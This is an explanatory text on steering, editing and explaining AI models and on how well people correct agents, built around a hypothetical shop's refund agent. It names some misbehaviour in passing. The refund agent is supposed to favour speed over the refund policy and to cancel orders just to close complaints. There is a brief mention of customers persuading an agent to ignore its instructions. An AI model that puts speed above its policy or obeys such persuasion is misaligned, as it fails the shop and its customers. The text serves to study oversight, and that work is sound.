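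In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by 16 points. The method was meant to adjust the model's internal state only when it fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, but this model's state for neutral text fell there too, so the method applied the full adjustment even on harmless questions. The same method did little harm when the researchers used it to make the model more compassionate.

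Knowing the side effects of steering in advance would help. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that similarity between the direction for the steered behaviour, such as politeness, and the directions for other behaviours explained at most 23 per cent of the side effects across 67 behaviours and three models. The paper reports that a purpose-built forecasting method can rank the likely side effects and predict whether each behaviour will increase or decrease.

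Side effects also depend on the language used. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the steered concept mostly appeared as strongly as before, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers lost more relevance. For the difference-of-averages method, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61. If the shop tested a steered agent only on English complaints, its Spanish customers could get much worse answers without anyone noticing.

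### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Model editing changes a few of the weights permanently, usually to replace one fact. The common approach, which *EngramEdit* (2026) describes, is to locate the fact first and then edit it. The locating step, causal tracing, works like this for the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. In one example it gives "Seattle" a probability of 92 per cent.
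2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1 per cent.
3. Keep the noise, but copy the internal state at one point from the normal run. See how much of the probability comes back.

The tracing effect at that point is

$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect suggests that information about the fact passes through that point. The editor then works out what the layer there must output for the model to give the new answer, and adjusts the layer's weights to produce that output.

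In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. They edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at several layers each and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

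One reason for this may be that editing was too easy. On average, edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But this supports the researchers' main point, because it means an editor can override a fact from many places where tracing doesn't find it. When they changed the task to closely resemble tracing, tracing results and editing success did become related, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

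Later work suggests that tracing doesn't always find the best layers to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), its results matched those layers almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33). Tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence's wording.

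Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, make the best case for locating a fact before editing it. They identified the components that look facts up, rather than the places where a fact has an effect, and changed only those components. Their edits held up better when the question came in a different format, were harder to undo by further training, and had fewer side effects. These findings are compatible with Hase and colleagues' main result, which concerns whether an edit changes the answer to the original prompt. Edits almost anywhere in the model can change that answer, but a lasting change may depend on understanding how the model retrieves the fact.

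Edits also interfere with one another. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) corrected wrong answers one after another and tested the results under realistic conditions. One method gave the corrected answer 40.5 per cent of the time, while the others averaged only 9.3 per cent. Edits can also make the explanation a person would need for the next edit less reliable. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a tool that translates a model's layers into readable features. A tool fitted to the original model became much less accurate as edits accumulated, so the researchers made only one edit per model.

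### Eight experts with a slider

Few studies have examined how people use these methods. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers for about 40 minutes each while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one of them had used steering before. In the first task, words written on an object misled the model about what the picture showed. In the second, the model assigned lower-status jobs to women, for example labelling a female doctor as a nurse.

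Participants first saw a list of the model's internal components, ranked by attribution, with example images that activated each one. Later they also got a slider for each component. Setting a slider to $m$ multiplied the component's activity by $1 + m$, so $m = -1$ switched the component off and $m = 1$ doubled its activity. Participants could rerun the model immediately to see whether the label changed.

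All eight participants corrected the label in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. With attributions alone, they could only suspect that a component was responsible. "One can already guess that it is probably because the text was recognized," one said. With the slider, they tested this by switching the component off and seeing how the model responded. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on that response, whereas those who had expressed strong trust before using the slider did so because the explanation seemed plausible.

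The perfect success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Both faults were visible in the pictures. The tasks also always came in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change in people's reasoning. A "fix" only had to produce the right label for the picture being shown. One participant succeeded in four attempts without ever recognising that the writing was the problem. Another increased the components for bananas until the model answered "Banana", which comes close to gaming the task because the model is no less likely to be fooled by the next piece of writing.

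Three participants warned that a correction to one image might not carry over to others, and three warned that changing one component might disturb the rest. One suggested showing a global score beside the slider, so that people could weigh a local correction against its effects elsewhere. That would be valuable, since switching off the component for "woman" might correct the doctor's label but spoil many others. The sliders also confused people. Only one of the eight participants understood what the sliders did to the model, and several thought that moving them changed its weights.

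### Who can reach these levers

Steering requires access to a model's internal state while it runs, and editing requires access to its weights. AxBench used open models for this reason. Developers have both kinds of access, as does a company that runs an open model on its own computers, but a shop that rents its agent's model from a supplier normally has neither. The supplier could offer a few tested sliders for steering the model without releasing the weights, but it would have to decide which side effects to let its customers cause.

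Concept bottlenecks are the exception because, once a developer has built one, a support worker can overwrite a concept on her screen without access to the model's internals. But she needs to know whether the model was trained to handle partial corrections. If it wasn't, fixing only the one error she is sure of may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

If the manager ran an open model herself, she could steer her agent towards following the policy, but its preference for speed would return as soon as she switched the steering off. Adding a sentence to the instructions takes less effort and, on the evidence so far, does less damage, so she should try that first. Steering becomes more attractive if customers learn to persuade the agent to ignore its instructions.

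## Whether explanations lead to better corrections

Experiments only partly support the expectation that people who understand an agent better will be better at correcting it. When Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper, people found many more bugs even though their understanding of a run barely improved. In other experiments, people understood a system better but made decisions about it that were no better, or even worse.

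### Predicting an agent and repairing it

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations of a small agent that had learned a game by trial and error. On a 25-square grid, the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, and it can chop down trees and walls that block its way. An explanation shows the agent's actual position next to one in which it would have chosen a different action. An earlier method looked for a position similar to the actual one, even if the agent could hardly reach it. RACCER looks for a position that the agent could reach in a few likely moves, and in which it would very probably choose the other action even if new trees grew in the meantime.

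The researchers compared the two methods in a study with 121 people. For each of two agents, participants looked at ten positions with explanations and then predicted the agent's next action in ten positions without any. One agent walked around walls because chopping them down is expensive, and the other chopped them down to save time. At the end, participants chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. Choosing between agents resembles a simple correction, since a manager can replace an agent that has the wrong priorities.

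*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested repairs more directly, using a simulated car that sometimes crashed on a motorway. The software searched the car's last five actions for a small change that would have prevented the crash, such as slowing down a moment earlier. Half of the sixty participants saw ten crashes with complete repairs, and the other half learned which action to change but not what to replace it with. All of them then looked at nine new crashes without explanations and had to work out which action should have been different and what the car should have done instead.

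| Task | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the game agent's next action | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| Choose the game agent that suits a purpose | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| Find the action that led to a crash | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Find an action that would have prevented it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. RACCER's explanations helped people predict single moves, but people choosing between the agents did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw ACTER's complete repairs rated them as more useful and actionable and felt more confident that they understood the car, but did not prevent more crashes. That confidence could do harm if it makes an overseer less likely to test a repair.

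Neither study included a group without explanations, so neither shows whether explanations are better than none. RACCER may also have done better partly because the earlier method it was compared with was weak. In a separate test on 500 positions, only 58 per cent of that method's counterfactuals led the agent to choose the action they were supposed to explain.

ACTER's result is less discouraging than it looks, because participants had to apply what they had learned from ten crashes to different ones. An overseer would normally have an explanation of the failure in front of her and could try the suggested repair. The software found a repair for 89 per cent of 247 crashes, and on average these repairs also worked in 85 per cent of simulated variations in the traffic. The study shows that explanations of ten crashes didn't teach people to repair new ones, not that people would do badly with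 a suggested repair at hand.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that calculated each price as a weighted sum of features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula had either two features or eight, but the researchers made sure both versions gave the same prices for the apartments they compared.

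In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at predicting what price the model would give. They were no more likely than the others to follow the model's price on ordinary apartments, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a mistake. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the formula had the information to notice this, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see it. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price, but the other, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had been sold. People who saw the formula estimated its price less accurately than those who didn't, and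 people with no model did better than either group. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices gave very similar results.

The later experiments suggest that people had probably overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them so much to look at. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared.

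A support worker reading a long trace could just as easily miss a refund larger than the price of the kettle. The shop's software could flag such oddities, at least those somebody has anticipated. The third experiment also supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice that overseers record their own opinion before they see the agent's.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when one shouldn't. Most experiments on over-reliance involve advice about one decision at a time, where the only correction a person can make is to override the advice.

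Explanations can make people less likely to correct an AI system's errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI system's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. After also reading an explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8 per cent. The explanation may have had little chance to change their minds because they had already seen the answer.

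*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. The gain is small, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reviewed data on 7,706 participants and found that people did only slightly better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Studies with a higher risk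 of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

Overall accuracy can also rise while people correct fewer of an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, staff follow 60 of the 80 right recommendations and override 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 70 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 68 of the right ones but override only 6 of the wrong ones, so they decide 74 cases correctly. If the mistakes they miss are expensive, a shop that employs them to catch mistakes is worse off despite the higher accuracy.

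Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it makes checking the AI's advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a person can check "Refuse, because the order dates from 4 March" in seconds if it comes with a link to the order. A well-written paragraph about fairness to other customers might make the refusal more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the AI's explanations felt they relied on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence felt they relied on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already trusted the AI may have preferred its explanations.

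### Telling whether a correction has worked

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people judge whether an agent behaves better after being corrected. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls and lava. They pointed out moves they would have made differently. The software then compared a small set of pre-trained agents and proposed the one that agreed most often with their corrections as the update.

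Each person went through five such rounds. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent better or worse, and divided the 280 people whose results they analysed into four groups:

- One group read only that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update.
- The second watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had just given feedback.
- The third watched both agents on a random board.
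- The fourth watched both agents on the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could reject an update. Rejecting one was often the right choice, since only 65 per cent of the updates in the first group improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards.

The board with the largest difference helped most when an update had done harm. People who saw it chose correctly for 72.7 per cent of harmful updates, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the board where they had given feedback. Their final agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the group that saw random boards and 8.11 in the group that had no choice.

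Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure of 42.0 per cent to people's tendency to assume that their feedback has helped. That is probably part of the reason, but an update can also improve an agent on one board and make it worse on most others. In the first group, 74 per cent of updates improved the score on the feedback board, while 65 per cent improved the average. Some people who accepted a harmful update may therefore have correctly judged what they saw. People who had watched the feedback board were right 89.8 per cent of the time about whether a helpful update had improved the agent on that board, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who had seen the largest difference.

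People's impressions were a poor guide to which display worked best. They rated the feedback board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, although it was much worse at revealing harmful updates. ACTER's participants also preferred explanations that didn't help them.

The manager of the kitchen-goods shop would make the same mistake if she changed her agent's instructions and tested them only on the kettle complaint that prompted the change. She should run the old and new versions several times on a large set of past complaints and read the ones where their decisions consistently differ. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board because they had a score they trusted. The manager has no such score, but she can still find the decisions that differ and judge them by the refund policy. She also needs a random sample of complaints to see how common each kind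 of difference is, because the most striking ones don't show that.

She would also benefit from learning how cases turned out, for instance whether a kettle the agent refused to refund was really faulty. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* points out that such feedback can help people assess both an AI's advice and their own decisions.

### What counts as a successful explanation

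Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers who explain the workings of models should judge their results by what people can do with them. They propose two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely a result specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Three things that the manager might learn about her agent would score as follows:

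| Result | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to urgency | Low | Low |
| The payment system should hold refunds on purchases more than 30 days old | High | Low |
| In a trial, that hold stopped late payments, and valid refunds went out as before | High | High |

Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, such as prompting, and to check that an intervention leaves a model's other abilities intact. Even researchers who care about usefulness often don't achieve it. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

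Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that such a checklist doesn't show how good a result could have been. Decision theory requires researchers to specify the task more exactly by stating which facts are uncertain, what the person can do, what information the person sees, how outcomes are scored, and how the information relates to the facts.

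Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work this out in detail. Let $R_X$ be the best average score that anyone could achieve by using the information $X$ about each case perfectly, and let $R_\varnothing$ be the best score without looking at individual cases. The difference is the value of the information:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

The effect of an explanation on real people is a separate quantity, $B_1 - B_0$, where $B_1$ is their average score with the explanation and $B_0$ is their average score without it.

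Suppose the support worker decides 100 late requests and should refuse 60 of them. She would get 60 right by refusing everyone. Someone who made perfect use of the orders, the policy and the customers' photographs would get 90 right, so that information can add 30 correct decisions. If staff get 70 right without an explanation and 76 with one, the explanation adds 6, and a better one could add up to 14 more. But if they already got 89 right without it, no explanation could have added more than one, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence about the explanation's quality.

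Guo and colleagues used this approach to reexamine two earlier studies. In one, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. A calculation beforehand could have predicted the small effect in this second study, because the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken into account.

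The study of hotel reviews also included a group that saw randomly highlighted words, and their accuracy rose by 7 points. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. An experiment needs a group that sees a meaningless explanation, just as a drug trial needs a placebo group.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a case and the model's prediction can't help a perfect reasoner who has both, because it adds no new information. Such explanations help people only by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise miss or misuse. An agent's trace can do more, because it may contain facts that people can't get from the complaint or the decision.

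### Counting the failures that a correction causes

The score for a correction has to include any new failures it causes. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 complaints and gets 100 wrong. Staff without an explanation fix 30 of these but cause 5 new failures, which leaves 75. Staff with an explanation fix 40 but cause 20, which leaves 80.

| | Failures fixed | New failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
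| Without an explanation | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| With an explanation | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Staff with the explanation fix a third more failures but improve the agent less overall. This could happen if the explanation correctly identified angry language as a cause, and staff added a broad rule that also blocked valid refunds to angry customers. Researchers who retested only the original 100 failures would conclude that the explanation had helped.

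The net gain treats all failures as equally serious. If fixing one is worth $v$ and causing one costs $h$, then $F$ fixes and $N$ new failures are together worth

$$vF - hN$$

Here the explanation leads to 10 more fixes and 15 more new failures, so it is worthwhile only if $10v > 15h$, that is, if a fix does more than one and a half times as much good as a new failure does harm. If the old failures were $40 refunds to people who didn't qualify, and the new ones are refusals to people whose kettles leak, the explanation does more harm than good. If the new failures only make customers wait a day for their money, it may be well worth having.

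A good experiment would give randomly chosen overseers the same agent and controls, along with a real explanation, a meaningless one or none. It would then test their changes on complaints they hadn't seen. The agent would have to use everyone's corrections in the same way, because in Merker and colleagues' robot study most of the measured benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. The researchers would also have to tell participants how they score new failures. Hullman objects that user studies often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions, and the ones on predicting and repairing agents used small simulated agents rather than agents built on language models.

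### Understanding before there is anything to correct

An explanation can be valuable even if nobody can act on it yet, as Orgad and colleagues accept. They mention a 2021 study that described part of a language model as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns call up stored information. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing models.

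Understanding can also help people anticipate failures that haven't happened. Suppose the manager learns of her agent's preference for speed only after she has put a hold on late refunds, so she changes nothing. Later, the shop considers letting the agent cancel orders. She can foresee that it will cancel an order rather than look for a missing parcel, because that closes the complaint faster. She couldn't have predicted this from a list of tested repairs for refunds. Decision theory can count this benefit in principle, but someone would first have to list the future decisions that the knowledge might improve, which is hardly possible for failures nobody has imagined.

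People can also use what they learn about an AI system to decide which tasks to give it, without changing the system. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

An auditor may also need to understand a model without being able to alter it. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit to detect whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The auditor saw up to five of the model's most important internal features at a time. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the auditor's accuracy improved by only 2 percentage points when it saw three features and 4 points when it saw five. Another language model played the auditor, so human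 auditors might use the features better or worse. An auditor who finds toxic training data can give the developer a reason to repair the model or a regulator a reason to intervene.

Finally, people may need an explanation to establish who is responsible for past harm. Suppose the shop has replaced its agent, and the polite customer the old agent refused on day 40 asks for compensation. If the shop's score caused the refusal, the shop should pay. If the underlying model ignored clear instructions, the shop may have a claim against its supplier. Nobody can correct the old agent by then, but the customer and the shop still need an accurate account of why it refused him.
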